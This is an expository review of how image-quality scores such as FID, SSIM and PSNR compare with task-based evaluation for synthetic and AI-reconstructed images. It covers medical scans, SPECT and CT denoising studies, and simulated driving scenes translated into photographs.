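In *Metric-Guided Synthetic Image Data Rendering for Deep Learning compatible with Agentic AI*, Radoynova, Pantze and colleagues (2026) rendered a photograph of a laboratory plate at three levels of realism. FID ranked the three in the intended order, at 122.8, 148.5 and 166.7, while PSNR and SSIM ranked the middle version slightly ahead of the most realistic one. But they computed FID from only six pieces of each image, far too few for a dependable value.

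### When a better picture gets a worse score

FID no longer reliably ranks the best image generators. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, compared ImageNet's real validation photographs with its training photographs and got an FID of 1.68. Many recent generators score 1.5 or lower, although people can still tell their pictures from photographs. The researchers trained a generator to lower FID directly and reached 0.72. When they trained on features from newer networks instead, the pictures looked better but FID was worse.

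FID can also rise because the subject matter of the images changes. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) increased the number of steps the generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes to make an image. An automatic score for individual image quality improved, but FID against a collection of everyday scenes got worse. Lee and Kim then split FID into contributions from separate directions in the feature space. Two thirds of the increase came from one direction, which runs from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of a single subject.

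FID measured a real difference between the generated collection and the reference, but the difference was not a fault in the pictures. An electric utility would have the same problem if it compared generated close-ups of insulators with photographs of whole poles. The reference collection therefore has to show what the generated images are supposed to show.

### Which network supplies the features

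Many medical researchers replace Inception-v3 with a network trained on scans. To test this practice, Woodland and colleagues trained StyleGAN2, an image generator, on chest X-rays and on liver, brain and heart scans. For each dataset they trained four versions of the generator, one normally and three with different methods of augmenting a small training set. They computed Fréchet distances with seven networks trained on ImageNet photographs and four trained on RadImageNet, a collection of 1.35 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images.

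Five specialists judged 20 images per generator, half of them real. Three radiologists also ranked the chest X-ray generators, and scores from all seven ImageNet networks put them in the same order. Scores from one of the RadImageNet networks put the normally trained generator first, although a radiologist had seen obviously distorted anatomy in several of its X-rays.

The liver scans show a similar contrast. The last two columns give the Fréchet distance divided by the distance between two halves of the real data, so lower values are better.

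| Training method | Generated scans that specialists took for real | Inception-v3 trained on ImageNet | Inception-v3 trained on RadImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20% | 1.48 | 3.67 |
| ADA | 24% | 1.24 | 1.89 |
| APA | 10% | 1.37 | 2.22 |
| DiffAugment | 34% | 0.78 | 4.67 |

Scores from the ImageNet network ranked the same generator first as the specialists did, while scores from the RadImageNet network ranked it last. Each percentage is based on only 50 verdicts, and even the ImageNet scores put APA ahead of normal training, which the specialists did not. Across all 16 generators, the strongest correlation with the specialists' ratings was 0.475. Woodland and colleagues call it significant, but its p-value of 0.064 is above their cut-off of 0.05.

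The result doesn't rule out every medical network. Nishankar and colleagues used a radiology network that was also trained on RadImageNet, but without labels, and it separated generated brain scans from real ones far better than Inception-v3 did. They had no human raters, so this shows only that the network responds to differences between real and generated scans, and some of those differences may not matter to a radiologist.

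Seyfarth, Frisch and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of reconstruction fidelity and evaluation in medical image synthesis*, damaged real lung CT scans and chest X-rays in 233 controlled ways. No score detected every fault. Swapping between an ImageNet network and a medical one changed whether a score detected a fault, or how severe the fault had to be, in 105 of 279 comparisons on CT and 107 of 176 on X-rays. Neither network was consistently better. On X-rays, the medical network detected brightness changes earlier, while the ImageNet network was more sensitive to poor image quality.

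They also found that paired scores are a poor guide to the quality of generated sets. Many medical generators work on images compressed by an autoencoder, which developers choose by how accurately it restores real images. Five measures of this accuracy, including PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, ranked 27 CT autoencoders almost identically. But when the researchers trained a generator on each autoencoder, the generator using the most accurate one ranked 22nd by FID. No radiologist compared the generated images, so it is unclear which autoencoder was the better choice.

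### Brain scans with known faults

Deo, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics that Matter*, made known alterations to real brain MRI scans showing tumours or blood vessels and measured the effect on about twenty scores. They also ran programs that outline the tumours or vessels, to see whether the altered images were still useful.

Generated images have no correct outline to check against, so the researchers trained another network to predict, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well each outline would overlap with a correct one. They also used these predictions for the altered real scans. The table shows the predicted overlap before each alteration and after its strongest version.

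| Alteration | FID and KID | Predicted overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Much worse | 0.907 to 0.799 |
| Rician noise, typical of MRI | Much worse | 0.907 to 0.451 |
| Poisson noise, which varies with brightness | Worse | 0.907 to 0.877 |
| Tumour edge blurred | Almost unchanged | 0.948 to 0.845 |
| Brightness inside the tumour altered | Almost unchanged | 0.948 to 0.881 |
| 45% of scans replaced with copies of training scans | Better | 0.907 to 0.909 |
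| Rarest arrangement of arteries removed | Better | 0.907 to 0.904 |
| 90% of scans from one scanner instead of 50% | Worse | 0.907 to 0.901 |
| Contrast between grey and white matter distorted | Worse | 0.907 to 0.908 |

FID and KID responded to changes that affected whole images or the make-up of the collection, but not to damage confined to the tumour. Precision, recall, LPIPS and DreamSim did not detect that damage either. The published chart is weak support for this, because it appears to scale each score's change relative to the others, and one measure of how features cluster changed so much that the rest would look flat regardless. The outlining program's performance fell by up to about a tenth as the tumour damage grew.

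The predicted overlap had the opposite weakness. The program outlines one scan at a time, and a copied scan is as easy to outline as a new one. The average overlap also won't fall if no generated scan shows a rare arrangement of arteries. Software trained on such a collection might fail on patients with that anatomy.

Copying training scans and missing variety improved FID, so a tester choosing the lowest value could pick the worse generator. Two other scores were more useful. *Authenticity*, which measures how much generated images differ from the training images, fell when Deo and colleagues added copies. *Recall*, the share of real images that have similar generated ones, was a better sign of the missing arteries. Most scores hardly changed when the researchers duplicated scans within the collection instead of copying them from the training data.

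Seyfarth and colleagues saw the same problem in finished generators. A separate copy detector flagged 625 of 800 scans from the CT generator with the best FID as suspiciously close to a training scan. It flagged 374 from the generator with the most accurate autoencoder.

Deo and colleagues also compared three types of generator on the blood-vessel scans. The predicted overlap was 0.91 for a diffusion model, 0.86 for a variational autoencoder (which builds images from compressed codes) and 0.67 for a GAN. Several set-level distances, however, were better for the GAN than for the autoencoder. A network trained on real scans predicted the overlaps, so they may be less accurate for generated scans.

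### Fidelity, memorisation and coverage

FID combines several properties in one number, and Nishankar and colleagues propose measuring three of them separately. *Fidelity* is a distance between the two collections, calculated much like KID but with the radiology network's features and a different similarity formula. *Memorisation* is the share of generated images that are closer to a real image than the typical distance between a real image and its nearest real neighbour. *Coverage* is the share of real images that have a generated image at least as close as their fifth-nearest real image.

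They compared 500 real brain scans with several other sets.

| Set compared with the real scans | Fidelity distance | Memorisation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real scans of other patients | 0 | 48% | 97% |
| Diffusion model trained on brain scans | 0.073 | 1% | 38% |
| Weaker generator of brain scans | 0.216 | 0% | 0.2% |
| Synthetic chest CT | 0.398 | 0% | 0% |

Of the generated sets, the diffusion model's came closest to the real scans in fidelity but covered only 38% of them, which FID would not have shown. The weaker generator made a different type of MRI scan from the reference, so part of its gap is due to scan type rather than quality.

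Coverage also avoids a flaw in recall. When the researchers randomly discarded 80% of the diffusion model's images, coverage fell from 38% to 15%, while recall rose from 9% to 31%. Recall defines "nearby" by the gaps between generated images, which widen when there are fewer images. Discarding images at random is a mild test, though, because a generator that fails to learn a rare anatomy leaves out one particular kind of image.

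Copying real images improves both fidelity and coverage scores, so the memorisation rate has to be reported with them. When the researchers replaced half of the generated scans with near-copies of real ones, the fidelity distance fell from 0.073 to 0.017, coverage rose from 38% to 98%, and memorisation rose from 1% to 51%.

A rate near 50% is ambiguous, however, because the real scans of other patients scored 48% without any copying. A generator whose images are as good as real scans and one that copies half its output would score almost the same. A tester who gets such a result needs a dedicated copy detector or has to look at the closest pairs of images.

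## Judging an image by the task it is meant for

The scores described so far measure resemblance to an original or to a collection of real images. A tester can instead use the images for their intended task and measure the result. With scans, that means asking readers to find previously confirmed lesions and counting how many they find. With street scenes, it could mean running a vehicle detector and comparing its detections with the known positions of the cars.

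Delfino and colleagues call judging an image by its intended task *task-based assessment*. They distinguish it from subjective assessment, where readers rate an image's overall quality, and from computed scores such as SSIM and RMSE. Computed scores cost the least and task-based tests cost the most, but only task-based tests measure whether an image can be used to answer the question a doctor ordered it for.

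### How the three kinds of assessment come apart

Delfino and colleagues added an artificial lesion to a brain scan, simulated fourfold and eightfold acceleration, and reconstructed each version with a conventional method and with a neural network. Both methods showed the lesion at fourfold acceleration and lost it at eightfold. The conventional eightfold image looked so bad that a radiologist would distrust it, but the network's looked fit for diagnosis. The network's eightfold image also had a lower RMSE than the conventional fourfold image, which still showed the lesion. Both a quality rating and RMSE would therefore have favoured an image without the lesion.

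That is a single constructed example, but Delfino and colleagues also describe a study by Jensen and colleagues in which three readers looked for liver metastases on CT. One set of scans used the standard radiation dose and conventional reconstruction, and the other used a reduced dose and AI reconstruction. The readers rated the AI images slightly higher (3.6 against 3.4 out of 5), and the metastases had a better signal-to-noise ratio in them (4.2 against 3.5). But the readers found 159 of 161 lesions on the standard scans and 136 on the AI ones. Because the dose and the software changed together, we can't tell how much of the drop in detection came from the AI.

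This result also complicates using expert opinion to measure validity, because the people who preferred the AI images were competent to judge them but still did worse with them. Having experts perform the task is therefore a stronger test than asking them whether an image looks usable.

Ratings and rankings also vary between experts. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* reports the agreement among six radiologists who ranked programs in the 2020 fastMRI challenge by how clearly the scans showed disease. Their agreement was 0.457 at fourfold acceleration and 0.386 at eightfold, where 1 is complete agreement.

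### A higher SSIM and a hidden lesion

The clearest numbers come from a simulation of SPECT, a scan in which a camera counts gamma rays from a radioactive tracer in the body. In *Investigating the limited performance of a deep-learning-based SPECT denoising approach*, Yu, Rahman and Jha (2022) generated images with a lumpy background, half of them with a round bright spot. They simulated each image at a normal gamma-ray count and at 20% of that count, and trained a network on 4,000 pairs to turn the low-count image into the normal-count one.

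| | Before denoising | After denoising |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 0.056 | 0.030 |
| SSIM | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Detection (AUC) | 0.805 | 0.665 |

AUC is the chance that an observer responds more strongly to a random image with the spot than to a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The network nearly doubled SSIM but removed almost half of the observer's advantage over guessing. Detection got worse for all 20 combinations of spot size and brightness. For the brightest spots, the loss in detection shrank as the spots got larger, which suggests that the network was blurring the images.

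The observer was a program like the one that looked for inserted lesions in low-dose CT scans. It passes the image through six filters, each of which responds to detail of a certain coarseness, so that every image becomes six numbers. From example images, it learns how these numbers differ on average when a spot is present, and how much they vary anyway. It then combines them into one response, and the clearer the separation between the two groups of responses, the higher the AUC:

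detectability² = Δᵀ K⁻¹ Δ

Δ is the average difference that the spot makes to the six numbers, and K is their covariance matrix, which describes the noise. With a single filter, detectability is the difference divided by the standard deviation. Suppose a lesion changes the filter's output by 10 and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. Detectability is then 2, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.92 if the noise follows a bell curve. If denoising halves the noise to 2.5 but shrinks the lesion's effect to 4, detectability drops to 1.6 and AUC to 0.87, even though the image looks cleaner.

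Yu, Rahman and colleagues (2023), in *Need for Objective Task-based Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based Denoising Methods*, found the same pattern in a more realistic simulation. They created 4,800 virtual patients with varying anatomy, half of whom had one of four types of heart defect, and simulated scans at 5% to 20% of the normal dose. Denoising improved SSIM and RMSE for every defect at every dose, but never significantly improved detection. It reduced the contrast of the defects along with the noise, and in some images it erased a real defect or created a false one.

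Much of this probably happens because the network was trained to minimise squared error, which one faded defect hardly affects. *DEMIST* (2023) describes a denoiser for heart scans whose training also penalised the loss of information needed for detection. Its images had very similar SSIM and RMSE to those from an ordinary denoiser, but the model observer detected defects in them significantly better.

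Kc and Zeng (2024), in *Assessing the performance of CT image denoisers using Laguerre-Gauss Channelized Hotelling Observer*, report similar results for CT. The best of their eight denoisers raised PSNR on quarter-dose patient scans from 35.2 to 39.0 dB and SSIM from 0.83 to 0.94. On simulated scans of a test object containing faint discs, detection was about the same with and without denoising, and worse than at full dose. The scores and the detection results came from different images, which weakens the comparison. *One Step Is Optimal* avoids that problem by inserting lesions into patient scans, and it found that networks that raised PSNR and SSIM lowered detectability.

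No radiologist read the images in these experiments. Model observers are usually given the lesion's shape and position, whereas a radiologist has to search for the lesion. The type of model observer used for the heart scans had matched human observers in earlier studies at about a tenth of the normal count, close to the doses simulated here. Model observers can also process thousands of images, which no panel of readers would do.

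### Processing that helps readers

Denoising adds no information about the patient, so it would not help a perfect observer. It can still help people, because noise may distract them more than it would a perfect observer.

In *Convolutional neural networks for improving image quality with noisy PET data*, three readers looked for lesions on images denoised by a network and on ordinary smoothed images. The network helped with very noisy scans. At 1 million counts, readers found about 40% of the lesions on the denoised images and 30% on the smoothed ones. The same network did harm when the scans were already good, at 20 million counts, where readers found 60% on the denoised images and 70% on the smoothed ones.

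Image quality and detection can also improve together. In *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases*, three readers' detection accuracy averaged 0.842 with a sharper reconstruction and 0.797 with the existing one. Most of the gain seems to have come from fewer false alarms, 244 instead of 332. Chen, Liu and Yang tested seven denoisers on lung scans in *Evaluating the impact of deep learning‐based image denoising on low‐dose CT*. Both SSIM and the accuracy of risk classification for solid nodules rose. Subsolid nodules, which are fainter, remained vulnerable to noise and denoising errors.

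An image can look better without measurably improving diagnosis. In *Deep learning reconstruction enhances image quality in contrast-enhanced CT venography*, readers checking CT scans for blood clots in the leg preferred an AI reconstruction, but their detection accuracy did not differ significantly between it and two older methods.

*Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026) offers a partial explanation for the mixed results. With simple linear reconstruction methods, which treat every image the same way, a gain in PSNR or SSIM often goes with better diagnosis. With neural networks it may not, because they process each image differently and can smooth away a detail in one place while sharpening another. In the paper's test, a network scored much higher than a conventional method on both PSNR and SSIM without a matching gain on the task.

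### Simulated roads translated into photographs

Software engineers face the same question when they test driving systems. A simulator can produce any traffic scene, but its pictures look artificial, so a network may behave differently on them than on a real road. Engineers therefore use image-to-image translators to make simulated scenes look like photographs. *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation* (Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2024) tests whether existing scores can identify a good translation.

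The study used two tasks. For vehicle detection, it used the YOLOv3 detector and 1,064 test pairs, each with a photograph from a moving car and a simulated replica of the same scene. For lane keeping, it used a one-sixteenth-scale model car on an 11-metre indoor track and DAVE-2, a network that takes a picture of the road as input and outputs a steering angle. No suitable pairs existed for lane keeping, so the researchers matched 197 by hand.

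Two image-translation models, pix2pix and CycleGAN, translated the simulated pictures into realistic ones. The researchers saved each model after about 10%, 50% and 90% of its training, giving six versions for each task, from crude to good. They then compared how each network behaved on a translated picture and on the real photograph. If the translation is good, the network should do about as well on both.

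The better translator depended on the task. Only the longest-trained CycleGAN gave vehicle-detection errors that did not differ significantly from those on photographs, while three of the six versions did so for lane keeping.

Lambertenghi and Stocco then computed 13 scores, three for whole sets of images and ten for single images, and correlated them with the networks' errors. Each single-image score gave six correlations per task, one for each version of the translators, and the table shows the lowest and highest. SSIM and PSNR should correlate negatively with error, while the other scores should correlate positively because they measure difference.

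| Score | Useful direction | Vehicle detection error | Lane-keeping error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | negative | −0.03 to 0.26 | −0.39 to −0.03 |
| PSNR | negative | −0.09 to 0.35 | −0.45 to −0.08 |
| Classifier perceptual loss | positive | 0.00 to 0.29 | 0.02 to 0.30 |
| General segmentation score | positive | −0.02 to 0.23 | −0.10 to 0.25 |
| Fitted segmentation, all classes | positive | −0.09 to 0.26 | 0.13 to 0.20 |
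| Fitted segmentation, one class | positive | 0.15 to 0.57 | 0.31 to 0.44 |

For vehicle detection, images with a higher SSIM mostly tended to cause larger errors, including among the pix2pix images. One likely reason is that the simulator's designers had placed trees, buildings and side roads by hand, so the background never quite matched the photograph. SSIM would drop more for a misplaced tree than for a smudged car in the distance. On the indoor track, where most of the picture is road or floor, a higher SSIM did go with smaller errors, but SSIM was nearly useless for predicting errors on the pix2pix images.

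Set-level scores looked better. FID had a correlation of 0.24 with vehicle detection error and 0.64 with lane-keeping error, and KID had a correlation of 0.54 with both. But each correlation seems to rest on only six sets of translated images, and with so few points a correlation of 0.64 can easily arise by chance.

### A score that compares only the object that matters

The last row of the table is Lambertenghi and Stocco's own score, which they call OC-TSS. It uses a *segmentation network*, a program that assigns every pixel to a class such as road or sky. They built the score as follows:

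1. They took SegFormer, a segmentation network that had already learned to label street scenes.
2. They trained it further on labelled pictures from their own task. For vehicle detection the classes were vehicle, road, environment and sky, and for lane keeping they were road and background.
3. For each translated picture, they compared the network's map of classes with the map for the original scene.
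4. They counted differences only in the class the task depends on, which was "vehicle" for the detector and "road" for the steering network.

Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, a car covers 400 of them, and the translator removes the car. Comparing all classes shows that 4% of the pixels changed, which a slightly different treeline could also cause. A comparison of vehicles alone shows that the whole car is missing.

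Most of the improvement came from dropping the irrelevant classes, which raised the correlations to between 0.31 and 0.44 on the track and up to 0.57 on the road. With all its classes, the fitted network did hardly better than the general segmentation score.

A correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation in error. For vehicle detection, the score did worst on the best translator, the longest-trained CycleGAN, where its correlation was 0.15 and accounted for about 2%. So it is better at recognising bad translations than at ranking good ones. Its correlations with the third behaviour measured, whether the network focused on the right part of the picture, mostly had the wrong sign.

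No people judged the translated images, so these figures show only agreement with two networks. The score also requires a network that can reliably segment the object. Such networks exist for cars and roads, but a utility with a few dozen photographs of cracked insulators would struggle to train one.

### Scores taken from a detector or a classifier

Chen and Negrut (2024), in *Instance Performance Difference*, compare objects instead of pixels. They wanted to know which of two rendering methods gave more realistic pictures of lunar terrain for training robots to detect rocks. A detector trained on real photographs looks for the same rock in the photograph and in the synthetic picture, and the program records how well the detector's box overlaps with the correct box in each, from 0 to 1. If the overlap is 0.8 in the photograph and 0.3 in the synthetic picture, the rock's difference is 0.5.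 The final score is the average difference over all rocks.

The program first matches the rocks by their overall arrangement, so the pictures need not line up exactly. A rock that the detector misses in both pictures counts as a perfect match, which suits a tester who wants synthetic pictures to be as hard as real ones. For this detector, a general-purpose rendering formula gave a closer match, with an average difference of 0.23, than the Hapke formula, which researchers have used to describe the Moon's surface and which averaged 0.32. The two synthetic sets differed from each other by only 0.03 to 0.05 when the detector had trained on one of them, so they were much closer to each other than to the real pictures.

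*Interpretable Similarity of Synthetic Image Utility* (Gatoula, Dimas and Iakovidis, 2025) proposes a utility score for synthetic medical images without originals. The method starts with a classifier trained on real images, for example to separate diseased from healthy tissue. The classifier consists of four small networks, one each for the green-red colour, the blue-yellow colour, the coarse light and dark areas, and the fine texture. Each network outputs a number between −1 and 1 for how strongly its aspect of the image supports the diagnosis. The utility score is the cosine similarity between an image's four numbers and the average for real images.

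If the real average is (0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.7), a synthetic image with (0.7, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8) scores 0.99. If the fourth number, texture, were −0.8 instead, the image would score 0.34. A user can see from the four numbers that texture caused the low score, but could not see this from LPIPS or FID.

To test the score, the researchers trained classifiers on synthetic images alone, using either a random selection or only images that scored at least 0.8, and then tested the classifiers on real images. The table gives the AUC for five of the many comparisons.

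| Images | Random selection | Selected by utility |
|---|---|---|
| Capsule endoscopy, 60% of the training set | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Capsule endoscopy, full training set | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Skin cancer against moles | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Retina | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Pneumonia on chest X-rays | 0.92 | 0.88 |

The paper's headline improvement of 54.6% comes from the first row. With random images, that classifier was right only 54% of the time, with almost no variation between runs, so it had probably failed to learn anything. On the skin images, the gain came with a weak generator. With a better one, selection raised the AUC only from 0.89 to 0.90. The utility score therefore seems most useful for improving a poor batch, and on good batches it sometimes does harm, perhaps because it favours typical images. The researchers did not compare the score with doctors' judgements.

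### Why quality scores and networks disagree

Drenkow and Unberath (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics*, explain the disagreement with a causal diagram. The image determines both the quality score and the network's answer. The score does not affect the answer, so the two can be correlated only if they depend on the same features of the image. A score fitted to viewers' opinions may respond to a grey haze that does not affect a classifier, but not to a change of texture that causes the classifier to make errors.

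The argument does not prove that the correlation must be weak, since shared features may well exist. The evidence that it is weak comes from the paper's experiments, which used 50,000 photographs altered in 15 ways at five strengths. They tested whether four quality scores that need no reference image could predict which pictures three classifiers would get right. The AUC was between 0.48 and 0.60, at best a little better than guessing. The experiments did not include PSNR or SSIM, although the paper's diagram also covers scores that use a reference image.

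Prediction was much better when the score came from a network doing the same task. For one classifier, the confidence of a different trained classifier gave an AUC of 0.83. Drenkow and Unberath also wanted a score that does not require training a classifier first, so they used CLIP to measure how well a picture matches the closest category name. This score had an AUC of 0.68 on single pictures. Averaged over each type and strength of alteration, its rank correlation with accuracy was 0.78, so it is better at comparing these conditions than at picking out individual pictures.

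The same reasoning explains the results on driving. A vehicle detector and a score restricted to vehicles both depend on the outlines of vehicles, whereas SSIM gives every patch of the image equal weight.

### Objections to using the task as the test

A network can succeed on a picture that an expert would reject. Drenkow and Unberath point to research showing that networks often rely on texture where people rely on shape, and that they learn shortcuts, cues that merely tend to accompany the right answer. If most of a utility's photographs of cracked insulators came from one old line with rusty fittings, a network might label any picture containing rust "cracked", even if the generator had painted over the crack. The object detector that researchers compared with seven people also passed pictures in which the people could not see the object.

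Filtering by similarity score also rejected pictures that people could read. For a tester, this is worse than accepting pictures people can't read, because the test is meant to find pictures that people can read and software can't.

Using the system under test to judge which images are valid is circular. Suppose 80 of 100 snowy pictures are valid. The system gets 70 of these right and 10 wrong, and of the 20 invalid pictures it gets 5 right and 15 wrong. Its true accuracy on valid pictures is 87.5%, but its measured accuracy without a filter is 75%. If the tester keeps only the pictures the system gets right, measured accuracy rises to 100%, and the filter removes all 10 real faults along with the 15 false alarms.

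A filter built on a different network would still remove many of the pictures on which the system under test fails, because networks tend to fail on the same pictures. Drenkow and Unberath found that one classifier's confidence predicted another's mistakes with an AUC of 0.83. OC-TSS has a milder version of this problem. It checks whether the car is still in place without using the system under test, but if heavy snow makes the segmentation network fail too, the car will appear to have vanished from a picture in which any driver could see it.

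The circularity largely disappears when the synthetic images are for training, because the utility can add them to its training set and measure the result on real photographs it has kept aside. This is the most direct evidence of usefulness for training, but it describes the set as a whole. A few mislabelled pictures would hardly change the result, and neither would the absence of a rare defect that is also missing from the kept-aside photographs. Similarly, Deo and colleagues' outlining program did as well on copied scans as on new ones.

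Delfino and colleagues note that hospitals use the same scanner for so many purposes that testing each one would be unworkable, and that a good result on one task may not carry over to another. In Pryde and colleagues' study, for instance, radiologists could still recognise an acute stroke on scans that had become unreliable for grading chronic damage. Most imaging devices reach the US market with a general description of their use, supported by laboratory tests and overall impressions of image quality, so a hospital that wants to use a fast AI scan to look for small liver metastases can't assume that anyone has tested it for that.

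### Where an expert still has to decide

Someone has to choose which objects matter before a program can score them. Lambertenghi and Stocco left out pedestrians because their street scenes contained few, which was reasonable for a study of vehicle detection. But if the same score were used to approve test images for a whole driving system, an image from which a pedestrian had vanished would pass. An engineer who knows what the system must react to would have to notice that the score leaves out pedestrians.

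Experts are also needed to mark the cracks in the photographs used to test crack detection. For a defect that the utility has seen only a few times, an inspector may be the only available detector. Inspectors also need to check for invented defects, because region scores miss them.

Image-similarity scores can mislead when the original image is itself flawed. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* describes 28 clinical scans that were degraded by patients' movement and then corrected by a network. PSNR and SSIM, computed against the original scans, would have been higher if the network had reproduced their faults. Two neuroradiologists who did not know which scans the network had corrected found significantly fewer artifacts in the corrected ones. They judged artifacts, not diagnoses, so a hospital would still need to check whether small lesions remain visible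 after correction.
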